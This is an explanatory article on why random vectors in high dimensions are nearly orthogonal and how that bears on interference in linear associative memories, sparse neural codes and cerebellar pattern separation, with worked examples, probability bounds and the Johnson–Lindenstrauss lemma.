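# Near-orthogonality of random vectors in high dimensions and interference between stored memories

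## Vectors, angles and interference in memory

In a space of many dimensions, two vectors that point in random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Researchers who study brains and artificial neural networks use this fact to explain how a network can spread each of many memories across the same connections and still recall one with little interference from the others. The geometry is undisputed, but it is less clear how much of the explanation follows from it, because real memories often resemble one another and random vectors rarely do.

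### Patterns of activity as vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, called coordinates, and its dimension, d, is the number of coordinates. The activity of a group of neurons can be written as a vector with one coordinate for each neuron. An embedding, which represents a word or a sentence inside a language model, is also a vector. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) took the simultaneous activity of a large group of neurons as the basic unit of memory. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Anderson represented each neuron's activity as a deviation from its resting rate, which allows coordinates to be negative.

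In pattern a, three neurons fire at 2, 1 and 2 units above rest, so a = (2, 1, 2). By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. Pattern b = (1, 2, 2) also has length 3. The dot product of a and b is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 8/9 or about 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees.

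That cosine is the *overlap* of the two patterns. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling every rate in a pattern leaves its overlaps unchanged, because overlap depends only on direction. Now let c = (2, 0, −2), so that the first neuron fires above its resting rate and the third below it. The dot product of a and c is 4 + 0 − 4 = 0. The two patterns are orthogonal even though the first and third neurons take part in both, because agreement at the first neuron cancels disagreement at the third. With thousands of coordinates, a great deal of this cancelling can occur. Two vectors are *nearly orthogonal* when their overlap is within a stated tolerance of 0.

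### A memory with two pairs

The easiest memory to work through by hand is the linear associative memory, which Anderson and Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, both described in 1972. It stores pairs of vectors. The *key* is the vector that looks a memory up, and the *value* is the vector that should come back. The key might be a smell, for example, and the value the place where an animal met it. Every key coordinate has a connection to every value coordinate, and storing a pair changes each connection by the product of the two coordinates at its ends. All pairs add their changes to the same connections. With two pairs, the connections form the matrix

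M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where each term is the table of products of one value with its key. To recall a memory, one multiplies M by the key.

Let the keys be k₁ = (1, 0, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1, 0), which are orthogonal, and let the values be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Storing the first pair gives the connection from input 1 to output 1 a strength of 1, and storing the second pair does the same for the connection from input 2 to output 2. Presenting k₁ activates only input 1, which activates only output 1, so the output is (1, 0), exactly v₁.

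If the second key is instead (0.5, 0.866, 0), it still has length 1, but its overlap with k₁ is now 0.5. Storing the second pair then gives the connection from input 2 to output 2 a strength of 0.866 and the connection from input 1 to output 2 a strength of 0.5. When k₁ arrives, input 1 drives both outputs, and the answer is (1, 0.5), or v₁ + 0.5v₂. The extra 0.5v₂ is *interference*, the error that other stored memories add when one memory is recalled, which Kohonen called crosstalk.

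The same arithmetic holds for any number of pairs. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, write the result as a signal plus interference:

M k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j), summed over every i other than j.

Each unwanted value appears in the answer in proportion to the dot product of its key with the key in use, so orthogonal keys give perfect recall. For keys of length 1 and values that are orthogonal to one another, *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) gives the exact cosine between the answer and the wanted value as 1/√(1 + S), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the key in use and all the others. In the example, the single overlap of 0.5 makes S equal to 0.25 and the cosine 0.894. A hundred other memories with overlaps of 0.1 each would interfere more, raising S to 1 and lowering the cosine to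 0.71.

The leak does no harm if a later step removes it. For example, a threshold of 0.7 on each output turns (1, 0.5) back into (1, 0), which restores the memory. Kohonen ran a similar small simulation with two binary patterns on a grid of 140 elements, using 4,000 memory elements that were each connected to two grid elements at random. When a cue closely resembled a stored pattern, applying a threshold to the output recovered most of that pattern. Kohonen attributed the missing portions to the incomplete set of connections. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) also states that stored vectors "need not be mutually orthogonal for retrieval to succeed".

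Interference also depends on the storage rule. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which treats a layer of an image-generating network as a memory of keys and values, credits Kohonen with handling non-orthogonal keys by choosing the matrix that minimizes the total squared recall error. For the two overlapping keys above, that matrix has rows (1, −0.577, 0) and (0, 1.155, 0). Multiplying it by k₁ gives (1, 0), and by k₂ gives (0, 1), so there is no leak even though the overlap is 0.5. However, the strengths for one pair now depend on the other pair's key, whereas the simple product rule needs only the pair being stored.

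### The claim in four steps

The popular explanation of low interference is a chain:

1. Random codes in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.
2. The codes of stored memories are random, or close enough to it.
3. Small overlaps between codes mean little interference in recall.
4. Therefore high dimension explains why stored memories interfere so little.

People who use the argument seldom spell it out in this much detail. *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics* (2026), which proposes memory hardware based on long binary vectors, argues in just two sentences that random vectors are almost certainly close to orthogonal and that this allows the brain to superimpose a vast number of patterns on one substrate "without catastrophic interference".

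The near-orthogonality of random codes is a theorem. Kanerva illustrates it in *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009) with strings of 10,000 random bits. Two such strings differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, and fewer than one in a billion strings differ from a given string in fewer than 4,700 places. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, each match adds 1 to the dot product and each mismatch subtracts 1. Dividing by 10,000 gives an overlap of 0 for 5,000 differences and 0.06 for 4,700, so hardly any random pair has an overlap above 0.06. In *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), Kanerva calls the endless supply of such vectors "a major reason for insisting on high dimensionality".

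Whether memories have random codes is an empirical question, but the early models assumed something like it. Anderson assumed in his calculations that stored patterns are uncorrelated. Kanerva acknowledged in a 2009 essay that randomness serves partly to simplify the analysis, but he also wanted the codes for *girl* and *boy* to be more similar than the codes for *girl* and *locomotive*. These aims conflict because a code that reflects meaning must give related things larger overlaps than chance would, and the theorem about independent random vectors does not cover such pairs.

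Zahn and colleagues base their objection on this point. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is a city in France" get nearby embeddings because training puts related sentences together. In their tests, a memory of the kind built above collapsed once it held tens of related facts. Keys clustered this way don't benefit from a space that could hold millions of nearly orthogonal ones.

Whether small overlaps lead to little interference depends on the memory model, as the two-pair example shows. A threshold or a different storage rule can remove the damage from a large overlap, and many small overlaps can together do more damage than one large one. The conclusion that high dimension keeps interference low is a causal claim, so it doesn't follow from the earlier steps alone, even if they are true. If learning has made the codes less similar, or a circuit has corrected errors in its output,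 interference may be low for reasons that have little to do with dimension.

### Sparse codes and pattern separation

In some brain regions, most neurons are silent at any moment, which reduces the overlap between codes. The *activity fraction*, f, is the share of units that are active in a code, and a code is *sparse* when f is small. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is either on (1) or off (0), and every code turns on 10 of them, so f is 0.01. Two random codes share an average of 0.1 of their 10 active neurons, so their average overlap is 0.01. If half the neurons were on in each code, the average overlap would be 0.5, however many neurons there were. High dimension alone therefore does not make on–off codes nearly orthogonal. The codes must also be sparse, or their activity must be measured from a baseline, as in Anderson's method. Kohonen remarked in passing that patterns with many zeros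 are usually approximately orthogonal.

For neurons with graded firing rates, *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) uses the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates in place of f. This equals the share of active neurons when all active neurons fire at the same rate.

*Pattern separation* converts similar inputs into codes that overlap less than the inputs did. It is one way to get nearly random codes from inputs that are far from random. The idea is best known from two theories of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Mossy fibres carry input to the cerebellum, where they contact a far larger population of tiny granule cells. The granule cells drive the Purkinje cells, which are the output of the cerebellar cortex.

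Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, called the relay from mossy fibres to granule cells "essentially a pattern separator". Suppose a granule cell fires only when all four mossy fibres in a particular group are active. If two inputs share half of their active fibres, they share only about 6% (0.5⁴) of their active groups of four, so the granule-cell codes overlap much less than the inputs. The reduction is smaller for very similar inputs. Those that share 90% of their active fibres still share about 66% of their active groups.

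Albus independently reached a similar view in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971). Albus imagined N input fibres feeding 100N cells, with at most 1% of the cells active at once, and argued that if the recoding is random, the resulting patterns are likely to be "highly dissimilar". That description fits a recoding that assigns each input an arbitrary pattern, but real connections, even random ones, preserve some of the similarity between inputs. In Albus's simulation, with 20 mossy fibres and 2,000 granule cells, two very similar inputs produced granule-cell patterns that were alike in some respects and easy to tell apart in others.

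*Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum* (Albus, 1989) reports that Marr expected learning to strengthen the synapses onto Purkinje cells, that Albus expected it to weaken them, and that experiments confirmed the weakening. The proposal about granule cells does not depend on whether learning strengthens or weakens these synapses.

*Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) lists the insect mushroom body and the hippocampus among other circuits with the same general shape. Rolls argues that sparse, strong and effectively random connections in the hippocampus (about 46 onto each receiving cell in the rat) make the stored patterns independent of one another. If this is correct, the brain produces some of the randomness that Anderson had to assume.

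### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether a given brain or machine meets them. For the calculations in his 1969 paper, Marr assumed that the terminals of 7,000 mossy fibres are distributed at random among 200,000 granule cells. In the same paper, he gave evidence that the real arrangement is not random, partly because terminals of one fibre tend to lie near each other. Marr thought a real cerebellum would still have at least the capacity he calculated from the random model.

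Simulations can drop such assumptions one at a time. *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation* (2021) includes a model of the granule-cell layer that varies both the share of active mossy fibres and the spatial correlation of their activity. Such simulations show what a circuit would do with inputs the modellers chose. Finding out what inputs and codes animals actually have requires recordings, which took decades to obtain from granule cells because the cells are very small and tightly packed. According to a 2026 review, *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, direct tests of Marr's idea were missing until very recently; an initial study was negative, but newer recordings point to a code that is both high-dimensional and sparse.

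Recordings can show that codes overlap little, but showing that memory depends on this low overlap requires an intervention, and interventions tend to change other things too. The GluA4 study used mice without a receptor that granule cells need for effective excitation. Removing the receptor weakens the input to the whole layer and may also alter the overlap between codes, so poor learning in these mice would not by itself show that overlap was the cause.

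Trained AI systems are easier to inspect than brains because researchers can read every coordinate of every vector. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports that embedding models with 384 to 1,024 coordinates concentrate their variance in about 16 effective dimensions, meaning directions along which the data vary substantially. The number of coordinates in those models therefore greatly overstates the space available for keeping memories from interfering with each other. This measurement is not direct evidence about brains, but it raises the question of whether the argument should use the number of coordinates or the effective dimension.

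## Why two random vectors are nearly orthogonal

We can show by counting matching bits that two of Kanerva's strings of 10,000 random bits almost never overlap by more than 0.06. Random directions in general are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and the basic proof takes a few lines, using only symmetry and Pythagoras's theorem.

### The typical size of the overlap

Let u and v be independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate the space until u = (1, 0, …, 0). Every direction is still equally likely for v after the rotation, and the overlap of u and v is now v₁, the first coordinate of v. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* pictures this in three dimensions as rotating the Earth until the first point becomes the north pole. The directions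 perpendicular to u then point to the equator.

The opposite directions v and −v are equally likely, so v₁ has mean 0. Since v has length 1, its squared coordinates add up to 1:

v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d² = 1.

No axis is special, so all d squares have the same average, which must be 1/d. The overlap has mean 0, so its variance equals its average square, 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes this argument in its proof that random points on a sphere lie close to the equator. The argument doesn't require the coordinates to be independent, and they aren't, because a large v₁ leaves less length for the rest.

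The formula agrees with Kanerva's count of mismatches, which gives the overlap a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1/√10,000. Because of the square root, halving the typical overlap takes four times as many dimensions.

This proof requires only v to be random. The vector u can be any vector chosen independently of v. A new random code is therefore nearly orthogonal to the code of any particular stored memory, even if that code is highly structured.

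The variance also limits how often large overlaps occur, though only weakly. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a known variance, the probability that an overlap is at least ε in size is at most 1/(dε²). For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 in 100. The true probability is about 1 in 10²³, and explaining the gap requires the whole distribution of the angle.

### The distribution of the angle

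On a globe, the points at an angle θ from the north pole form a circle of latitude, and its circumference is proportional to sin θ. There is more room near the equator than near the poles, so a random point is more likely to land there. In d dimensions the points at angle θ form a sphere of radius sin θ with one dimension fewer, and its size grows as (sin θ)^(d−2). Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the probability density of the angle as

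h(θ) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) × (sin θ)^(d−2), for θ between 0 and 180 degrees.

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and it is used here only to make the total probability 1 (with θ in radians).

In two dimensions the exponent is 0 and the density is flat, so two random vectors are as likely to meet at an angle near 5 degrees as near 90. In three dimensions the density peaks gently at 90 degrees, and an angle near 60 degrees is 87% as likely as one near 90. That ratio falls to 32% in ten dimensions and to less than one in a million in a hundred dimensions, where 0.866, the sine of 60 degrees, is raised to the 98th power.

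The density of the overlap ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions this density is constant, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, credits Archimedes with the underlying fact about the sphere. The values in the table follow from these formulas, and the third column converts one standard deviation of the overlap into an angle.

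| Dimension d | Standard deviation of the overlap | The same spread as an angle | Share of pairs with an overlap beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 90 ± 35.3° | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 ± 5.7° | 32% |
| 384 | 0.051 | 90 ± 2.9° | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 90 ± 0.57° | about 1 in 10²³ |

Whether a hundred dimensions count as "high" depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Nearly a third of random pairs in a hundred dimensions overlap by more than 0.1, but hardly any overlap by more than 0.4.

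The row for 384 dimensions matches the text embeddings in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which expects an angle of 90 degrees between unrelated directions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the same distribution to test significance. More than 99.7% of random pairs have overlaps within three standard deviations of 0, so it treats a larger similarity between embeddings as more than chance. Both papers model chance by assuming that every direction is equally likely.

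Reports of simulations need to include the spread of the overlaps as well as the average. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* draws 1,000 pairs of vectors in 100 dimensions and finds an average overlap of 0.00043. This average agrees with the theory, but it isn't evidence of near-orthogonality, because positive and negative overlaps cancel in three dimensions too. The evidence is the standard deviation of 0.1, which would be much larger in three dimensions.

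As d grows, the distribution of the angle θ approaches a normal distribution. *On the Distribution of Angles Between the N Shortest Vectors* (Södergren, 2010) proves this by scaling up the angle's deviation from 90 degrees by √d. If θ = π/2 + t/√d in radians, then (sin θ)^(d−2) becomes cos(t/√d)^(d−2), which tends to the normal curve exp(−t²/2).

Cai and colleagues extend the result to all the pairs in a large collection. They take n random vectors, compute the angle between every pair, and multiply each angle's deviation from 90 degrees by √(d−2). As n and d both grow, the histogram of these scaled deviations converges to the standard normal curve, however fast one grows relative to the other. The exact distribution is already very close to normal at d = 5. The histogram describes only typical pairs, and the smallest angle among many vectors can be much smaller than a typical one.

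### The tail bound

The bell curve suggests that large overlaps are exponentially rare, but a limit as d goes to infinity guarantees nothing at any particular d. The following bound holds at every d:

P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

To see where it comes from, let u be the north pole again. The overlap is at least ε when v lands in a cap around the north pole, and at most −ε when v lands in the matching cap around the south pole. Ball shows in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997) that each cap covers at most exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. The lines from the cap to the centre of the ball form a cone, which takes up the same share of the ball's volume as the cap does of the sphere's surface. If ε is no more than 1/√2, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−ε²). Volume scales with the d-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has (1−ε²)^(d/2) of the original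 volume. This is at most exp(−dε²/2), because 1 − x never exceeds exp(−x). For a fixed ε, the fraction shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the smaller ball can fill much of the original in three dimensions and almost none of it in a thousand.

Removing both caps leaves a band around the equator. A band that extends to a height of 0.1 on either side of the equator covers a tenth of an ordinary sphere, 68% of the sphere in 100 dimensions, and practically all of it in 10,000. Any direction can serve as the pole, so in high dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. This happens because the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical point has no large coordinate along any axis chosen in advance.

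Klartag proves a bound that is tighter for large overlaps. If v₁² is at least ε², the squares of the last d − 2 coordinates of v add up to at most 1 − ε². By an extension of Archimedes's result, those coordinates are uniformly distributed in the (d − 2)-dimensional unit ball when v is a random point on the sphere. The probability that they fall within radius √(1−ε²) is therefore (1−ε²)^((d−2)/2), which is an upper bound on the combined probability of the two caps.

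Cai and colleagues instead bound the angle. They show that it differs from 90 degrees by δ or more with probability at most K√d (cos δ)^(d−2), where K is a constant they don't specify. They present this as more precise than general concentration inequalities. An angle that differs from 90 degrees by δ has an overlap of size sin δ, so with ε = sin δ, (cos δ)^(d−2) equals Klartag's (1−ε²)^((d−2)/2). Klartag's bound needs neither K nor the factor √d, so it is better for calculations. The bound with K still shows how the tolerance can shrink as d grows. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, it implies that the angle is within about 3 degrees of a right angle except with a probability of order 1/d.

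In 100 dimensions, the exact probability of an overlap of 0.5 or more is about 0.1 in a million. The simple exponential bound gives 7.5 in a million, and Klartag's gives 0.75 in a million. For an overlap of 0.1 or more, the simple bound gives 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. These bounds are useful for ruling out large overlaps, but the standard deviation is a better guide to ordinary ones.

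The idea began in physics. If a gas has a fixed total energy, the list of all its molecules' velocity components is a point on a sphere with an enormous number of dimensions, and any single component follows a bell curve almost exactly. Klartag writes that Diaconis and Freedman, in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory* (1987), looked for this observation in Poincaré's writings without success and found it in a 1914 book by Émile Borel.

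Paul Lévy generalized it a few years later. He showed that, among all regions that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest set of points within a given distance of it. Almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to a given hemisphere, so almost every point is also close to any other region that covers half the surface. A function that changes only gradually across the sphere therefore has nearly the same value at almost every point. The overlap with a fixed vector is one such function, and that value is 0. Mathematicians now use the term *concentration of measure* for the tendency of a quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables to stay very close to its typical value. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, dates its real beginning to the early 1970s, when Vitali Milman used it in a new proof of a theorem about nearly round slices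 of high-dimensional shapes.

### Which random vectors the result covers

The argument so far assumes that all directions are equally likely. This is true of vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a common variance, because their probability density depends only on their length. Dividing such a vector by its length therefore gives a uniformly random point on the sphere. *Mathematics of Data Science* warns against drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 and then rescaling. A cube extends further towards its corners than towards the middles of its faces, so the resulting directions are concentrated towards the corners.

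Codes with independent entries of +1 and −1 can point only to the corners of a cube, so they need a proof of their own. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) and University of Washington's *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction*, a set of lecture notes, both supply one from standard inequalities for sums of independent variables. Here is a short version. The product of two independent random signs is itself a random sign, so the overlap S is the average of d random signs. It has mean 0 and variance 1/d, as before. For any positive λ, S is at least ε exactly when exp(λS) is at least exp(λε). A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so

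P(S ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε) × cosh(λ/d)^d ≤ exp(−λε + λ²/(2d)).

The hyperbolic cosine cosh(λ/d) is the average of exp(λ/d) and exp(−λ/d), one for each sign, and cosh(x) is at most exp(x²/2). Setting λ = dε gives the bound exp(−dε²/2), which doubles to 2 exp(−dε²/2) when negative overlaps are included. This is the same bound as for the sphere, even though a code of this kind has only 2^d possible values.

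*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives looser conditions that cover other distributions. If the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and finite variance and fourth moment (the average fourth power), the overlap of two independent vectors fluctuates around 0 on a scale of 1/√d. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 meets these conditions, so it produces nearly orthogonal vectors even though their directions are not uniformly distributed.

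The argument for near-orthogonality assumes that the coordinates are independent. If every coordinate of a code equals the first, any two codes have an overlap of 1 or −1, regardless of the number of dimensions. Weaker correlations have smaller effects, but these still matter a great deal for memories that resemble one another.

The requirement of mean 0 is just as important. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) considers coordinates drawn uniformly between two numbers s and t, and shows that the overlap then settles on

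(3/4) × (1 + st/(s² + st + t²)).

This value is 0 for a range centred on 0, and 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees, for coordinates between 0 and 1. In the simulation with 100 dimensions described earlier, making every coordinate positive raised the average overlap from almost 0 to 0.639, or about 50 degrees, close to the theoretical limit of 2/π, or 0.637. The overlap still concentrates tightly in all these examples, but when the coordinates are all positive it concentrates well above 0, so the vectors are unsuitable as orthogonal codes.

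When d is large and the coordinates are independent with a common distribution, the dot product is close to d times the square of their mean, and each squared length is close to d times the mean of their squares. The overlap is therefore close to the squared mean divided by the mean square, which gives both limits. Rolls uses this ratio in place of f, and it is above 0 for any code made of raw firing rates.

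### Codes made of zeros and ones

Suppose each code has d units, of which exactly fd, chosen at random, are on (1) and the rest are off (0). The mean of the coordinates is f, and so is the mean of their squares, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The rule then gives a typical overlap of f²/f = f.

The spread comes from comparing these codes with *centred* ones, in which each unit's activity is measured from the average f. An active unit then counts as 1 − f and a silent one as −f. If two codes have s active units in common, their ordinary overlap is s/(fd). After centring, their dot product is s − f²d and each squared length is fd(1−f). If c stands for the centred overlap, a little algebra gives

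overlap = f + (1−f) × c.

For random codes, c has mean 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1/√d. The ordinary overlap is therefore about f ± (1−f)/√d. Its average is the activity fraction f, and increasing the dimension d only reduces the scatter around that average.

| d | f | Active units | Shared active units | Overlap | Angle at the mean overlap | Overlap after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
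| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 ± 8 | 0.5 ± 0.016 | 60° | 0 ± 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.030 | 87° | 0 ± 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 25,000 ± 79 | 0.5 ± 0.0016 | 60° | 0 ± 0.0032 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 250 ± 15 | 0.05 ± 0.0030 | 87° | 0 ± 0.0032 |

Cutting the activity fraction f from 0.5 to 0.05 at d = 1,000 increases the angle from 60 to 87 degrees, whereas a hundredfold increase in dimension leaves it unchanged. The scatter of the overlap grows from 0.016 to 0.030 because the factor 1 − f is larger for a sparse code.

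On–off codes all point partly in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which every unit is equally active. The overlap of a code with that direction is √f, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees for f = 0.5 and 77 degrees for f = 0.05. Because they share this component, two codes are on average less than 90 degrees apart. Centring removes the shared component, and the overlap between two codes returns to 0 ± 1/√d for any activity fraction. At f = 0.5 the centred entries are +0.5 and −0.5, so the code is a scaled version of the +1 and −1 codes.

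The formula assumes that every code has the same number of active units. If each unit instead turns on independently with probability f, that number varies from code to code and the scatter is somewhat wider. For d = 1,000 and f = 0.5, the scatter is 0.019 instead of 0.016. The bell curve is also a poor description of very sparse codes. With 50 active units out of 1,000, the overlap can change only in steps of 0.02, and about 7% of pairs share no active units, which makes them exactly orthogonal.

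For codes with a fixed number of active units, only one of the two vectors needs to be centred, because the dot product of a centred code with an uncentred one is also s − f²d. A linear associative memory could therefore store centred keys and still accept raw on–off patterns as cues. Anderson measured firing from a resting rate, which has the same effect only if that rate equals the neuron's average activity.

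Subtracting one common average also fails when some units fire more often than others. Suppose half the units never fire and the other half each fire with probability 0.1, so that f is still 0.05. The average overlap is then 0.1 instead of 0.05, because all the activity falls within the same half of the units. Subtracting 0.05 from every unit reduces the average overlap only to about 0.053, whatever the dimension. Subtracting each unit's own average reduces it to 0.

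## How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit, and how small overlaps add up

The tail bound applies to one pair of random vectors, but a memory with n codes has n(n−1)/2 pairs. A thousand codes make about half a million pairs, so even a rare large overlap has many chances to occur. Interference depends on both the largest overlap between any two codes, which grows very slowly with n, and the sum of one code's squared overlaps with all the others, which grows in proportion to n.

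### Counting with the union bound

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. It does not require the events to be independent, which helps here because the overlaps are not. For example, if u is very close to both v and w, then v and w must be close to each other.

For n independent random vectors, each pair has an overlap of size ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Adding this up over all pairs gives

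P(some overlap reaches ε) ≤ n(n−1)/2 × 2 exp(−dε²/2) < n² exp(−dε²/2).

The right-hand side equals 1 when n = exp(dε²/4). Up to that many random vectors have some chance of all staying within the tolerance, so a set of that size must exist. Using a tenth as many vectors cuts the risk of failure to at most 1%. *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) reaches the same exponent by adding the vectors one at a time.

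Choosing vectors carefully fits more of them than drawing them at random. Suppose we add vectors one at a time, and each new one can be any vector whose overlaps with the earlier ones stay within ε. Each vector already chosen rules out two opposite caps of the sphere, which together cover at most about exp(−dε²/2) of the surface. There is room for another vector until the caps cover the whole sphere, which takes at least about exp(dε²/2) vectors. In *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, Kainen and Kůrková prove this lower bound on the maximum.

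These formulas are the basis for the popular claim that high-dimensional spaces contain "exponentially many pairwise almost orthogonal vectors" (*Blessing of dimensionality*, 2018). The table tests this claim for a tolerance of ε = 0.1.

| Dimension d | Exactly orthogonal vectors | Random vectors, exp(dε²/4) | Chosen vectors, exp(dε²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 148 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 3.3 million |
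| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |

In 1,000 dimensions, the formula for random vectors gives 12, far fewer than the 1,000 vectors along the coordinate axes, which don't overlap. The union bound explains only part of this gap. Even with the exact tail probability, a random set of about 30 vectors has only an even chance of staying within the tolerance. The formula's count exceeds the number of axes from about 3,200 dimensions, and at 10,000 dimensions it is seven million times that number. Tolerance matters as much as dimension. At ε = 0.2, the formula gives 22,000 random vectors even in 1,000 dimensions.

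When the dimension d is large, almost every pair of the 2^d vectors with entries of +1 and −1 is nearly orthogonal, but pairs that differ in a single coordinate have an overlap of 1 − 2/d. The difference between "almost every pair" and "every pair" is easy to miss when reading a remark by Richard Hamming, a founder of information theory. Kainen and Kůrková quote him as saying that a space of many dimensions has almost 2^d almost perpendicular lines.

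### The largest overlap among n random vectors

Setting n² exp(−dε²/2) equal to 1 and solving for ε gives an estimate of the largest overlap in a random collection:

largest overlap ≈ √(4 ln n / d).

Cai and colleagues prove that the largest overlap is about this size when ln n grows no faster than √d. In 10,000 dimensions, where a typical overlap is 0.01, the formula gives 0.053 for a thousand vectors and 0.074 for a million. Squaring the number of vectors multiplies the largest overlap by only √2. The formula slightly overestimates the largest overlap, because the full theorem subtracts ln ln n from 4 ln n. For a thousand vectors, the true value is nearer 0.048.

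As d increases, the smallest angle in the collection depends on how fast n grows. If ln n becomes negligible compared with d, as it does when n is any fixed power of d, the smallest angle tends to 90 degrees. If n grows like exp(βd) for some constant β, the largest overlap tends to √(1 − exp(−4β)). With β = 0.01 this limit is 0.198, so the smallest angle tends to about 79 degrees rather than 90. If n grows faster than any such exponential, the smallest angle tends to 0.

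Exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors therefore fit only if the tolerance is fixed. For small β, the limit is close to √(4β), so a tolerance of ε allows a β of about ε²/4. The union bound gives the same exponent, so no sharper argument could improve it much for independent random vectors.

In low dimensions, chance overlaps can be large. Cai and colleagues calculate that 50 unrelated variables, each measured 30 times, can produce a correlation as high as 0.615 by chance. Anyone comparing 50 patterns recorded from 30 neurons has to allow for chance correlations of about this size.

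### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Simon (2025), in *Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, traced the slogan's citation in a machine-learning paper to a brief remark that cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma guarantees that, for any n points in a space of any dimension, some linear map into d dimensions changes every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that d is at least about 8 ln n / ε².

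The standard proof uses a random projection and another union bound. A projection into d dimensions distorts a given distance too much with probability δ when d is about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε². *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) proves that the constant 4 is best possible in the limit of small ε and δ. There are about n²/2 distances to preserve, so δ must be about 2/n², which makes d roughly 8 ln n/ε².

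Applying the lemma to the origin and n orthogonal unit vectors in n dimensions gives nearly orthogonal vectors. The map roughly preserves the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, so it also roughly preserves their right angles.

This route gives a much weaker bound than necessary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calculates that in 768 dimensions, the width of several well-known language models, the lemma guarantees only 13 vectors with overlaps of up to about a third. Applying the union bound directly to random vectors gives exp(768/36), or nearly two billion. The lemma gives fewer because converting distances into overlaps halves the usable tolerance, which divides the exponent by four, and the lemma's constant of 8 halves the exponent again.

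Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for almost the full range of ε, some sets of n points need a dimension of order ln n / ε², whatever map one uses. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining range with a construction found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Up to a constant factor, the required dimension is the smallest of ln(2 + ε²n)/ε², n − 1 and the original dimension.

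These results concern the hardest sets of points, so they do not limit the number of nearly orthogonal vectors. Larsen and Nelson point out that, for very small ε, error-correcting codes give larger nearly orthogonal sets than the lemma does.

### Known sets and upper limits

The exact maximum number of nearly orthogonal vectors is unknown for most dimensions and tolerances. Luisto derives an upper bound by counting how many separate caps, one pair for each vector, would fit in the sphere's total surface area. For overlaps of up to 0.1 in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 10¹³⁴. It is of little practical use, since the same method gives a bound of about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly orthogonal vectors, when the true maximum is 768. The bound is this loose because caps on a high-dimensional sphere leave most of the surface empty however they are packed.

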